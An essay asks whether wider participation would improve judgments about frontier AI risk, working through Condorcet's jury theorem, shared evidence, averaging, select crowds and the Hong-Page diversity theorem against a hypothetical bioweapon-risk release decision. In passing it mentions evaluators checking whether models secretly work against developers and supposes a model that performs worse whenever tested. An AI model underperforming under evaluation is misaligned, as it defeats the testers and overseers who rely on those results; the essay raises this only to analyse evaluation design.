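# Would wider participation improve judgments about AI risk? The epistemic arguments and the expertise objection

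## What the argument claims and which judgments it concerns

An epistemic argument for a way of making decisions is an argument that it tends to produce correct judgments. Democratic theorists have long made such arguments for giving many people a say in politics, and the same reasoning extends to decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A fairly small group of people now judges how dangerous those systems are. If larger and more varied groups judge better than small groups of experts, wider participation should make these judgments more accurate. Whether it would depends on who joins, what they judge, and how their participation would reduce error.

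### Fairness and accuracy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* entry divides justifications of democracy into intrinsic ones, which appeal to values in the method itself, and instrumental ones, which appeal to its results. The philosopher Peter Singer offers an intrinsic justification when he defends majority voting as a fair compromise among people who each want their own way. Carol Gould offers another, arguing from liberty that everyone should have an equal share of control over collective decisions because those decisions shape everyone's life. Neither argument depends on voters being right, and a people's right to govern itself includes, within limits, the right to make bad decisions.

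Instrumental arguments for democracy depend on its results, but many of them have little to do with accuracy. John Stuart Mill's argument, for example, is about incentives: rulers who share power with more people have to take more people's interests into account. The epistemic argument is the narrower claim that, under the right conditions, democratic procedures are more reliable than the alternatives at reaching decisions that are correct by a standard independent of the procedure.

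David Estlund's *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* argues that fairness alone cannot justify voting, and that its defenders also need a standard for good decisions that doesn't depend on the vote. When people disagree over two options, nothing is fairer than flipping a coin, so anyone who thinks a coin flip is a poor way to settle a serious political question must want something besides fairness. Adding discussion does not remove the difficulty. If citizens debate and then draw lots among the options that still have some support, the draw is perfectly fair but ignores how many people the debate convinced. A defender of voting may reply that debate matters because it lets the better reasons win, but this reply already assumes that some reasons are better than others whatever the result of the vote.

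Estlund uses "procedure-independent" to mean independent of the actual procedure that produced the decision. For example, whether a model can guide a novice through the steps of making a pathogen does not depend on how a panel votes. The political theorist Joshua Cohen, quoted in Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and its Challenges* (2015), made an independent standard of this kind the first element of an epistemic account of voting. The second is that votes express beliefs about what meets the standard, not personal preferences, and the third is that people revise their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. On this account, a panel member who votes against a release because she dislikes the company may be using her vote properly, but she supplies no evidence about the risk.

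The epistemic case for democracy, unlike the fairness case, also depends on how well democracies actually judge. Michael Hannon's *Betting Democracy on Epistemology* separates two theses: that democratic procedures must have epistemic value to be legitimate, and that they do have it. Epistemic democrats accept both. Someone who accepts only the first, and thinks that voters judge badly, has a reason to prefer rule by the knowledgeable. Someone who rejects the first can defend democracy on grounds of fairness however badly voters judge. Whether wider participation would improve judgments about AI risk concerns the second thesis, and a negative answer would not undermine the fairness arguments.

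Some epistemic theorists do not use the independent standard. In *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, Fabienne Peter (2008) counts a democratic decision as legitimate if the process met certain conditions of political and epistemic fairness, with no further test of the outcome. That may be a good theory of legitimacy, but it cannot be used to determine whether a citizens' panel would estimate the danger of a model more accurately than the model's developer, because comparing accuracy requires an independent standard.

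### Who judges frontier AI risk now

Developers make most of the judgments about AI risk. They test their own models, write reports on the risks and decide what to release, though they have begun to give outsiders access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), in October 2026 the company started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, employee-like access to its systems. An outside assessor with this kind of continuing access is called an embedded evaluator. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that the team has six people and cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has narrower access. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's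 approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. None of the four tasks concerns biological weapons. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

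Governments have their own institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The British institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of testing frontier models and states that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. The institute cannot count on access to every new model. In September, Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to their new models.

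Timing also limits who can judge AI risk. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, although some of the most severe risks can arise while the developer is still using the model internally. The people who now judge are thus mostly specialists in AI or in the hazards it might worsen, and developers largely set the terms on which they see the evidence. "Wider participation" means adding people to this group.

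### One release decision, four judgments

Suppose a developer has trained a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Should it release the model? The question sounds like a single judgment, but anyone who answers it has to settle four:

- (a) what the model can do;
- (b) how likely serious harm is if the developer releases it;
- (c) who would be harmed, and how badly;
- (d) how much risk is acceptable, and how strong the evidence of safety must be.

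This list includes both kinds of question that Whittlestone and Clarke (2022) distinguish in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*: empirical questions about the risks and benefits of AI, and normative questions about what a beneficial use of it would be. Their example of a normative question is privacy. Nearly everyone wants AI systems to protect it, but most people would presumably give up some of it for life-saving medical treatments, and there may be no clear way to decide between groups that would make this tradeoff differently.

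Testers can settle much of what a model can do, often before its release. The quantity that matters is uplift, which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains as the help a model gives a user beyond what that person already knows. The article describes DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI built with the American institute, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on it, and they were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best at about 67 percent. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Results like these let an observer check assessors' expectations without waiting for a catastrophe. But they don't measure what a person could accomplish with the answers, which is the real worry. To measure that, testers would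 have to give the model to one group of novices, leave another group with ordinary search tools, and compare how far each got on a harmless stand-in task.

The likelihood of serious harm can also be checked, in principle, because an attack that used the model either happens within, say, five years or does not. But one outcome is weak evidence about a probability. Suppose one assessor puts the chance of an attack at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. If no attack follows, the second assessor has not been proved wrong, since five years without an attack had a 90 percent chance on her estimate and a 99 percent chance on the first assessor's. Even ten comparable and unrelated releases without an attack would have had about a 35 percent chance on her view and 90 percent on his, which favours him by a factor of only 2.6. Observers can score people's forecasts only over many questions,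 for instance by checking whether the events to which someone gave a 10 percent chance happened about one time in ten. And if the developer withholds the model, nobody ever learns what its release would have led to.

Who would be harmed, and how badly, is partly a factual question and partly a question of values. After an outbreak, epidemiologists can count the dead and the sick in each place and compare the count with earlier predictions, but they may find it hard to say how much of the harm the model caused. Whittlestone and Clarke point out that researchers struggle to separate the effects of AI from those of other technologies and social changes, even after the effects have occurred. Judging how bad the harm is also partly requires weighing different kinds of harm, such as a year of closed schools against a given number of deaths, which can't be done by counting alone.

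The acceptable level of risk is different in kind, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability that release leads to serious harm, *R* the loss if it does, and *W* the loss from withholding a model that would have done no harm (the research not done, the patients not helped). Leave other costs aside. Release then has the lower expected loss when *pR* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when

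*p* < *W* / (*W* + *R*).

Someone who regards the harm as 99 times worse than the needless delay should accept release when *p* is below 1 in 100. Someone who regards it as 999 times worse should accept release only when *p* is below 1 in 1,000. If both put *p* at 1 in 200, they reach opposite decisions despite agreeing about every fact, and no later event will show which of them had the right ratio. The ratio also determines how strong the evidence of safety must be, since it takes far more testing to show that a probability is below 1 in 1,000 than below 1 in 100.

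The question of how much risk is acceptable may still have a right answer. Estlund assumes that some political choices are better than others by standards that are in some way objective, and he gives the justice of a tax system as an example. On that view, some attitudes to risk may simply be mistaken. Schwartzberg is more doubtful, because she thinks that most questions before a democracy do not plausibly have true or false answers. She adds that models of collective prediction will help little if most democratic work consists of arguing over ends. Testing the epistemic argument does not require settling this dispute, because on either view there are no agreed answers against which to score judgments about acceptable risk. One strategy that Hannon describes is to measure how well a procedure does where the answers are uncontroversial and extrapolate to where they are contested. Extrapolating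 from chemistry questions to forecasts of misuse is already questionable. Inferring good judgment about acceptable risk from a good forecasting record requires a further assumption, which the record does not support.

Keeping the judgments apart also matters because the same people, with the same beliefs, can reach opposite decisions depending on which questions they vote on. Suppose a biologist, a security analyst and a forecaster vote on the release, and each would withhold the model only if it gives real help and someone would try to use that help. The biologist believes both. The security analyst believes that someone would try but that the model gives no real help. The forecaster believes that the help is real but that nobody would try. If they vote on the release itself, they favour it two to one. If they vote on the two grounds separately, a majority accepts each one, which together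 imply that the developer should withhold the model. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a group "judges well" without saying which question it voted on.

### Who might join, and how they might help

Proposals for wider participation often don't specify who the new participants would be. In the release case, four different kinds of people could take part. Specialists from other fields or countries, such as virologists, public health officials or arms control inspectors, know things that AI developers may not. Their knowledge would mostly bear on what the model can do and how an attack might unfold. Skilled forecasters can be good at estimating how likely events are without knowing any biology. The best known are superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments.

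Affected people are those who would bear the consequences, including hospital staff who would treat the first cases, residents of places with weak health systems, and patients who might lose a useful tool if the developer withheld it. They know most about how harm would reach them and what they would lose. Randomly chosen citizens have no special knowledge or stake. They would usually take part through a mini-public, a randomly selected group that hears evidence, discusses it and makes recommendations. A large mini-public is called a citizens' assembly. Evidence that one of these kinds of people judges well doesn't show how well the others judge. For example, the results of a forecasting tournament aren't evidence about citizens' assemblies, and a good virologist may be a poor forecaster.

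Epistemic democrats and their allies argue that such additions could reduce error in four ways. First, when many people judge the same question and their mistakes are unrelated, the mistakes tend to cancel out, an idea the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet formalised in his jury theorem. Second, people who approach a problem in different ways may solve it where a group of similar experts gets stuck, as the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in defending democracy against rule by experts. Third, consultation and discussion can combine facts known to different participants. Fourth, outsiders can catch errors that insiders miss because the insiders share the same training, evidence or interests. The expertise objection is that judging frontier AI risk takes specialised and partly secret knowledge, so people without it would add more error than they remove.

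## Voting and averaging: when larger groups are more accurate

The argument that mistakes cancel out has one version for votes and another for numerical estimates. Both depend on how accurate each person is and whether people make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and the majority decides. Call the probability that one person answers correctly that person's competence, *p*. Condorcet's theorem, published in 1785, has two conditions. Everyone has the same competence, which is above one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that one person's error does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. For *n* voters, the probability that the majority is right is

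*P*(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with *k* running from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*, and each term is the probability that exactly *k* voters are right. With three voters of competence 0.6, all three are right 21.6 percent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 percent of the time, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time.

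Larger groups of weak voters are surprisingly accurate. If 101 people each have a competence of 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, their majority is right about 84 percent of the time. With 1,001 such people, the figure is about 99.9 percent. Individual competence still matters a great deal. Five specialists with a competence of 0.8 reach about 94 percent, and matching them takes roughly 245 voters at 0.55.

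Adding two voters to an odd-sized group changes the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote and both newcomers vote against it. When each voter's chance of being right, *p*, is above one half, one-vote majorities are more often correct than wrong, by a ratio of *p* to 1 − *p*. The newcomers therefore have more chances to overturn a correct result than to fix a wrong one. But they are also both right more often than both wrong, by the square of that ratio. Overall, they fix more results than they overturn, so the larger group is more accurate.

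When competence is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With a competence of 0.45, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 16 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is almost never right. Competence can fall below one half even on ordinary questions. An article in RetailWire gives the example "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?", which most people get wrong (the capital is Harrisburg). Polling more of the same public would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

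List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended the theorem to questions with more than two possible answers, decided by plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins. They proved that if each independent voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, the correct option is the most likely to win, and its chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Each voter's chance of being right can therefore be well below one half. With *k* options and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, any chance above 1/*k* is enough. In one of their examples with five options, each voter picks the correct one with probability 0.3, three wrong ones with probability 0.2 each, and the last with probability 0.1. The correct option wins outright 65 percent of the time with 51 voters and 98 percent of the time with 301.

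When voters are only slightly more likely to choose the correct option than any other, a group needs many more members to become reliable. With three options, if each voter has a 0.34 probability of choosing the correct one and a 0.33 probability of choosing each of the others, even 1,001 voters choose correctly only 49 percent of the time. The extension also fails when one wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If 40 percent of people tend to choose the right answer and 45 percent tend to choose the same wrong one, a larger electorate is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

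### Adding people who know less

Condorcet's theorem compares a small group with a larger group of equally competent people. But wider participation usually adds people to an existing group, and the newcomers may know less about the question. Suppose five specialists with a competence of 0.8 are judging whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and two randomly chosen citizens with a competence of 0.55 join them. The specialists reach a correct three-to-two majority about 20 percent of the time and a wrong one about 5 percent. The citizens therefore have four times as many chances to overturn a narrow correct result as a narrow wrong one, and the group's accuracy falls from 94.2 to 91.6 percent.

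Adding a few more citizens lowers accuracy further. With about two dozen of them, the majority is right only about 85 percent of the time, and the group needs roughly 185 citizens to match the accuracy of the five specialists alone. By contrast, adding two newcomers with a competence of 0.7 would raise accuracy to 94.9 percent. In this example, a pair of newcomers raises accuracy only if their competence exceeds two thirds, well above the one half that Condorcet's theorem requires. Specialists from a neighbouring field might well exceed two thirds on a technical question.

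*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) reports that when voters are independent, the most accurate rule for a two-way choice gives each vote a weight that rises with competence. The weight is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), so one specialist in the example counts for about seven citizens. Two citizens could then never overturn the specialists' majority, but seven who agreed could tip a three-to-two split among the specialists. With the right weights, adding independent voters never reduces accuracy, but somebody has to know those weights.

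Dietrich and Spiekermann describe one way to defend large groups when competence varies, which is to compare groups drawn afresh from the same population instead of adding weaker members to a strong group. This supports making a mini-public larger, since a random sample of 500 citizens is no less competent on average than a sample of 50, but it does not support adding citizens to a panel of virologists.

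The other defence is that nobody knows who the competent people are. Any proxy, such as a university degree, might mislead, and excluding people on that basis might lower the group's accuracy. If an organiser cannot tell which candidates are more competent, a larger group is the better choice. This argument has some force for forecasts of AI misuse, because few people have a record that others can check. It has much less force for questions about laboratory technique, because an organiser can be fairly confident that virologists know more about growing viruses than randomly chosen citizens do.

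### Evidence that everyone shares

Voters who have never met can still fail Condorcet's independence condition if they rely on the same evidence, because a report that misleads one of them probably misleads most of them. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not stop them from relying on the same report.

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, worked out how shared evidence affects the theorem. Their example is a trial in which the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Every juror sees the hair and none can think of an innocent explanation, so adding jurors does not help. In the version published in 2004, they suggest that many expert panels are in the same position.

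They model this by separating the facts from the evidence. The facts produce one body of evidence, which each juror interprets independently. Competence now means the probability of interpreting the evidence as an ideal observer would. An ideal observer makes the best possible use of the evidence without knowing the truth. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to reach the ideal interpretation. But that interpretation is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the probability of a correct verdict converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

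Suppose the evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time, whichever answer is true. A majority is correct if it interprets sound evidence well or misinterprets misleading evidence. If *M* is the probability that the majority interprets the evidence well, the chance of a correct verdict is 0.7*M* + 0.3(1 − *M*), or 0.3 + 0.4*M*. Even if *M* is 1, the chance is only 70 percent. The table compares this with Condorcet's case, in which the voters are fully independent.

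| Voters | Competence 0.55, independent | Competence 0.55, shared evidence | Competence 0.8, independent | Competence 0.8, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 52% | 80% | 62% |
| 5 | 59% | 54% | 94% | 68% |
| 101 | 84% | 64% | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 70% | over 99.9% | 70% |

Five specialists come within about two percentage points of the highest accuracy their shared evidence allows, so more readers of the same evidence can add very little. New evidence can help much more. One person who follows the majority of three independent tests, each right 70 percent of the time, is right 78 percent of the time. A group that reads only one of those tests can't do better than 70 percent, however large it is.

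Dietrich and Spiekermann explain why assuming that voters are independent once the evidence is fixed does not restore near-certainty. Independence is plausible only if the analyst holds fixed everything that influences several voters at once, including any misleading evidence. But in some of those fixed circumstances most people get the answer wrong, so competence is not always above one half. Independence and competence above one half are each plausible under some description of the problem, but almost never under the same one.

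They therefore replace the competence condition with a weaker one. Competence may sometimes fall below one half, as long as it exceeds one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For instance, a competence of 0.55 must be at least as common as one of 0.45. Reliability still rises with group size, but only up to a ceiling, which is the probability that circumstances favour the truth plus half the probability that they favour neither side. If circumstances favour the truth 60 percent of the time, are neutral 20 percent of the time and mislead 20 percent of the time, the ceiling is 70 percent.

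After this revision, defenders claim only that larger groups are more reliable, up to a limit set by the evidence, and no longer that very large groups are almost infallible. Estlund had rejected the earlier version's competence assumption and thought the theorem too weak a foundation for democracy, and Henry Richardson had rejected its independence assumption. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that such objections often carry less weight against the revised theorems. That seems right, but the revised claim is also much less useful to someone who wants to add people to an already competent panel. Under it, a large electorate can at best interpret the evidence about as well as an ideal observer would, and a few good specialists can already come close to that.

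### Averaging estimates

Many judgments about risk are numbers, which a group can average. The classic case is a contest at a cattle fair in 1906, where about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) recounts that the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. It also describes a class whose average guess at the number of jelly beans in a jar was 871, when the jar held 850. Only one of the 56 individual guesses was closer.

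An identity explains how an average can beat most of the guesses that go into it:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

The variance is the average squared difference between each guess and the group's average. The identity can be derived by writing each person's error as the difference between their guess and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. When this sum is squared and averaged over the group, the cross terms vanish because the differences between the guesses and their average add up to zero. This leaves the variance plus the squared error of the average.

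For example, suppose the true value is 10. Guesses of 2, 6 and 16 have an average of 8, which misses by 2. Guesses of 6, 7 and 8 have an average of 7, which misses by 3. The people in the second group are much more accurate individually, with an average squared error of 9.7 against 38.7. But their guesses are all too low and vary little (a variance of 0.7 against 34.7), so averaging removes almost none of their error. In the first group, the guesses fall on both sides of the true value, so their errors partly cancel.

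Landemore's book on democracy builds on this result under the name Diversity Prediction Theorem, according to *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), a review on the blog Equality by Lot. The identity holds for any set of numbers, so it needs no assumptions about competence or independence, but it also gives no assurance that adding people will help. A newcomer whose guess is far from the others adds to the variance but usually adds to the average squared error as well, and the net effect depends on where the truth is. If three people who guess 0 join the group that guessed 2, 6 and 16, the average falls to 4 and its error grows from 2 to 6. The average squared error nearly doubles, to 69.3, while the variance falls slightly, to 33.3.

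An organiser choosing a group before anyone knows the answer needs a claim about what to expect. Suppose that each person's error is zero on average and has a typical size of *s*, and that any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The expected squared error of an average of *n* guesses is then

*s*²/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*rs*².

As the group grows, this approaches *rs*², much as shared evidence limits the accuracy of votes. If *r* is 0.3, a thousand people do only slightly better than three judges whose errors are uncorrelated. A bias that everyone shares adds its full square to the error, however large the group. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the theorem for estimates, under which the average converges on the truth, requires individual estimates to be correct on average, a condition they call suspicious.

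### Small, selected crowds

If some people are better judges and an organiser can tell who they are, it may be best to average only the best few. Goldstein and his colleagues tested this on a fantasy football game based on the English Premier League, in which each manager picks a captain every week whose points count double. They ranked 61,635 managers with a simple model based only on their results from earlier seasons, formed crowds of various sizes from the top of the ranking, and gave each crowd the captain that most of its members had picked.

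Copying the captain choices of a randomly chosen manager earned an average of 212 points over the 2012–13 season. Copying the whole crowd's most popular choices earned about 280, and a random group of about 30 managers did roughly as well. Crowds of the top-ranked managers, at every size up to 10,000, scored above 300, although 93 percent of the top 10,000 scored below 300 individually. Past results explained only about a fifth of the differences between managers' scores, but that was enough to pick out a better crowd.

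They also built a model in which a large group can be less accurate than a small one even when every member is better than chance. The best manager is right 80 percent of the time, and each additional manager's advantage over a coin toss is 2 percent smaller than the previous one's. The most accurate group has 61 members. Groups of several thousand do worse than the best manager alone, because the many members who are barely better than chance outvote the few who know more.

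Goldstein and colleagues use a similar model to derive a rule of thumb for large groups whose members are about equally noisy, which is that adding a person helps if their advantage over a coin toss is at least half the group's average advantage. In a group that averages 70 percent accuracy, a newcomer at 60 percent helps and one at 59 percent does not. Goldstein and colleagues give another reason to leave out weaker judges, that stronger judges may already have taken the weaker judges' information into account.

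The psychologists Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) studied the same idea in *The wisdom of select crowds*, using numerical judgments that included estimates of temperatures and prices and professional forecasts of economic indicators. Goldstein and his colleagues write that this and earlier work generally shows that some small subgroup beats the whole group and nearly all of its members. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, where Soll and Larrick work, presents the select crowd as a better choice than the whole crowd in some settings.

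Selection has to use real evidence of skill. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* found that pooling the predictions of the 32 participants who rated themselves extremely knowledgeable gave a worse result than pooling everyone's. A simple majority of the participants who did well on a knowledge test was no more accurate than the full sample. A panel of people who call themselves AI experts, or who know many facts about AI, might therefore have no advantage in prediction. A fantasy football organiser also has years of results for every player on the same task that the player will do next, and no such record exists for AI risk.

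Small groups can do well even when their members are chosen at random. In *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos used simulations and mathematical analysis and found that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate when a committee faces a mixture of easy and hard questions. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, gives the best size as around five to seven for choices such as which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms. For example, suppose that half the questions are easy and half are deceptive, and that each person has an 80 percent chance of answering an easy question correctly and a 40 percent chance of answering a deceptive one correctly. One person is right on 60 percent of all the questions, and a group of five voting by majority is right on 63 percent. A group of 101 is right on only 51 percent, because it gets nearly all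 the easy questions right but nearly all the deceptive ones wrong.

### What the model can do

In the release example, the developer's judgment (a) is about what its new model can do. The yes-or-no question might be whether the model gives a novice substantially more help in making a particular pathogen than ordinary search tools do. Testers can check the answer, at least roughly, so competence has a clear meaning. Whether competence is above one half depends on the case, and there are good reasons to worry about the case that matters most, when the model really is dangerous.

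One reason is precedent. If earlier models gave little real help, people who expect the next one to be similar have usually been right, and will continue to be until the first dangerous model arrives. Another reason is that "this model can take a novice through the whole process" is a much more specific claim than its denial. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss such cases as "incredible truths". Evidence that fits a specific claim often fits similar claims too, so people tend to miss the claim when it is true, even if they would rarely accept it when it is false.

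An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a vote. Suppose one in twenty new models is dangerous, and an assessor correctly clears 95 percent of harmless models but recognises only 30 percent of dangerous ones. She is right about 92 percent of the time overall, so she appears highly competent. Replace her with 1,001 similar assessors whose judgments are independent of one another for a given type of model. Their majority will almost certainly clear every model, harmless or dangerous, so the group is right 95 percent of the time and has better overall accuracy than she does. But suppose releasing a dangerous model does 99 times as much harm as needlessly withholding a harmless one. Over twenty models, the single assessor's expected harm is equivalent to about 70 needless delays, and the group's is equivalent to 99.

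The majority rule fails in this example even though the votes contain enough information to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. About 50 of the 1,001 assessors would object to a harmless model and about 300 to a dangerous one, so a rule that paused release when 150 or more objected would be right almost every time. To set such a threshold, an organiser would need to know roughly how often these assessors raise false alarms. The rule would still fail if the assessors relied on the same misleading evidence.

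Shared evidence is a serious concern here, because developers run most of the tests and write the reports that others read. If every member of a panel relies on the same risk report, the report limits how accurate the panel can be, however many members it has and whether they are citizens or outside specialists. If the report shows only that the model answers chemistry questions well, citizens without laboratory experience might be wrong in the opposite direction from the assessors in the example. A detailed and confident answer may look like a working recipe to someone who cannot see that a crucial step is missing. If most citizens make that mistake, their competence on a harmless model is below one half, and a bigger panel is more likely to reject it.

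Outside specialists who run their own tests are in a better position because they add new evidence as well as more people to interpret it. This is closer to Condorcet's original conditions, but separate tests can still share a flaw. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of several doctors testing one patient for a virus, where something about the patient's body could spoil every test. Similarly, if a model performed worse whenever it was tested, several separate teams could all conclude that it was harmless. The case for adding evaluators is therefore strongest when they use different methods.

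### How likely serious harm is

Judgment (b), the likelihood of serious harm after release, suits averaging better than voting. If the chance of an attack within five years is 10 percent, a competent group of any size will vote for "no attack" because it is the likelier outcome. The vote would be right nine times out of ten, but the developer could not learn from it whether the chance was 10 percent or 0.1 percent. Someone whose limit is a risk of 1 in 100 would accept release at 0.1 percent but not at 10 percent.

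How the group averages its estimates matters more here than in guessing the weight of an ox. Suppose four assessors put the chance of an attack at 0.1 percent and a fifth puts it at 10 percent. The mean is about 2.1 percent and the median is 0.1 percent. If the limit is 1 percent, the developer should withhold the model if it uses the mean and release it if it uses the median. The averaging identity does not settle which to use, because it concerns squared differences in percentage points. If the true chance is 1 percent, estimates of 0.1 and 2 percent are nearly equally bad on that measure, though the first is too low by a factor of ten and the second too high by a factor of two. Adding citizens or affected people who give high estimates could therefore change the decision without anyone learning anything about the threat.

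Assessors are likely to share errors in these estimates too, because they all have the same short history of AI misuse to go on. If no attack has happened yet, virologists, forecasters and randomly chosen citizens may all find this reassuring, although it may show only that earlier models were too weak to help. Adding more assessors of any kind would not correct that. If their errors do differ, and an organiser knows how they did on other questions, the selected-crowd studies suggest averaging the forecasts of those with the best records instead of everyone's. However, those records would mostly come from other subjects, so they would be a weaker guide than the managers' past seasons were in fantasy football.

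## Diverse problem solvers against the most able ones

Voting and averaging combine judgments that people have already made. When people work on a problem together, one member may also improve a proposal that another could not take any further. In such work, cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, might matter more than individual skill. The best-known argument for this view is in Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulations, groups of randomly chosen problem solvers did better than groups of the best individual performers.

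### A search around a ring

The possible solutions to a problem are 2,000 points on a ring, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A solver wants to reach a point with a high value but can look only a few steps ahead. Her method is an ordered list of three different step sizes between 1 and 12, such as (1, 4, 11).

Hong and Page illustrate the search on a smaller ring of 200 points, with this solver starting at point 194. She first looks one step ahead, at 195. If it is no better, she looks four steps ahead, at 198. If that is better, she moves there and looks 11 steps ahead, which is point 9 because the ring wraps around. She keeps going through her list until none of the three steps leads to a better point. She is then stuck at a local optimum, although better points may exist elsewhere.

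A solver's score is the value of the point where she gets stuck, averaged over all 2,000 starting points. Since the order of the steps matters, there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers. In a group, the first member searches until she is stuck, the next continues from that point, and they keep taking turns until nobody can find an improvement.

Hong and Page compared groups of the highest-scoring solvers with groups of randomly chosen ones. The table gives the groups' average scores over 50 trials.

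| Setting | Best solvers | Random solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 solvers, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 solvers, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 solvers, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

Their explanation is that the best solvers tend to resemble one another, so they get stuck in the same places. They measured diversity by how often two solvers' lists have different numbers in the same position. With ten solvers and steps up to 12, diversity was 71 percent for the best group and 91 percent for the random one.

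Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reproduced the result in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. They ran the simulation with groups of nine on 1,000 rings, and the random group won on 97.6 percent of them. But the solvers hardly differ in ability. In a run that Hong and Page describe as representative, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so randomly chosen solvers were nearly as able as the best ones. The gap in ability between virologists and randomly chosen citizens would be much larger on a question about growing viruses.

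### The theorem and a small example

Hong and Page also proved a theorem meant to explain the simulation. Let *V* be a function that gives each solution a value between 0 and 1, and let *m* be the single best solution, so that *V*(*m*) = 1. A solver is a function *φ* that takes any starting solution *x* to the solution *φ*(*x*) where she gets stuck. The theorem has four conditions:

- Improvement: *V*(*φ*(*x*)) ≥ *V*(*x*) and *φ*(*φ*(*x*)) = *φ*(*x*) for every *x*. A solver never makes a solution worse, and a second attempt gets her no further than the first.
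- Difficulty: for every solver *φ* there is some *x* with *φ*(*x*) ≠ *m*. Nobody finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Diversity: for every *x* other than *m* there is some solver with *φ*(*x*) ≠ *x*. Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can move on.
- Uniqueness: one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under these conditions, with probability one, there are two group sizes, a smaller *N*₁ and a larger *N*, such that *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers together do better than the *N*₁ individually best of *N* randomly drawn solvers. The same solver can be drawn many times.

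*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega 2023) gives an example, with values rescaled here, that shows how the theorem works. A problem has four solutions, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100. Ann can improve 25 to 50 and 75 to 100. Bob can improve only 50 to 75, and Cal only 25 to 50. The table shows where each person or pair ends up from each starting solution.

| Start | Ann | Bob | Cal | Ann and a copy of Ann | Ann and Bob | Ann and Cal | Bob and Cal |
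|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 50 | 50 | 75 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 75 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 68.75 | 68.75 | 75 | 100 | 75 | 81.25 |

Ann is the best solver, but adding a copy of her doesn't help because the copy also gets stuck at 50. Bob can move from 50 to 75, and Ann can then finish. Cal is as able as Bob but adds nothing to Ann because he gets stuck at 50 too. A newcomer's value to a group therefore depends on whether she can make progress where the others cannot, which can't be judged from her individual score. Romaniega writes that a group without the best solver cannot outperform her in this example, but Bob and Cal together average 81.25 to Ann's 75.

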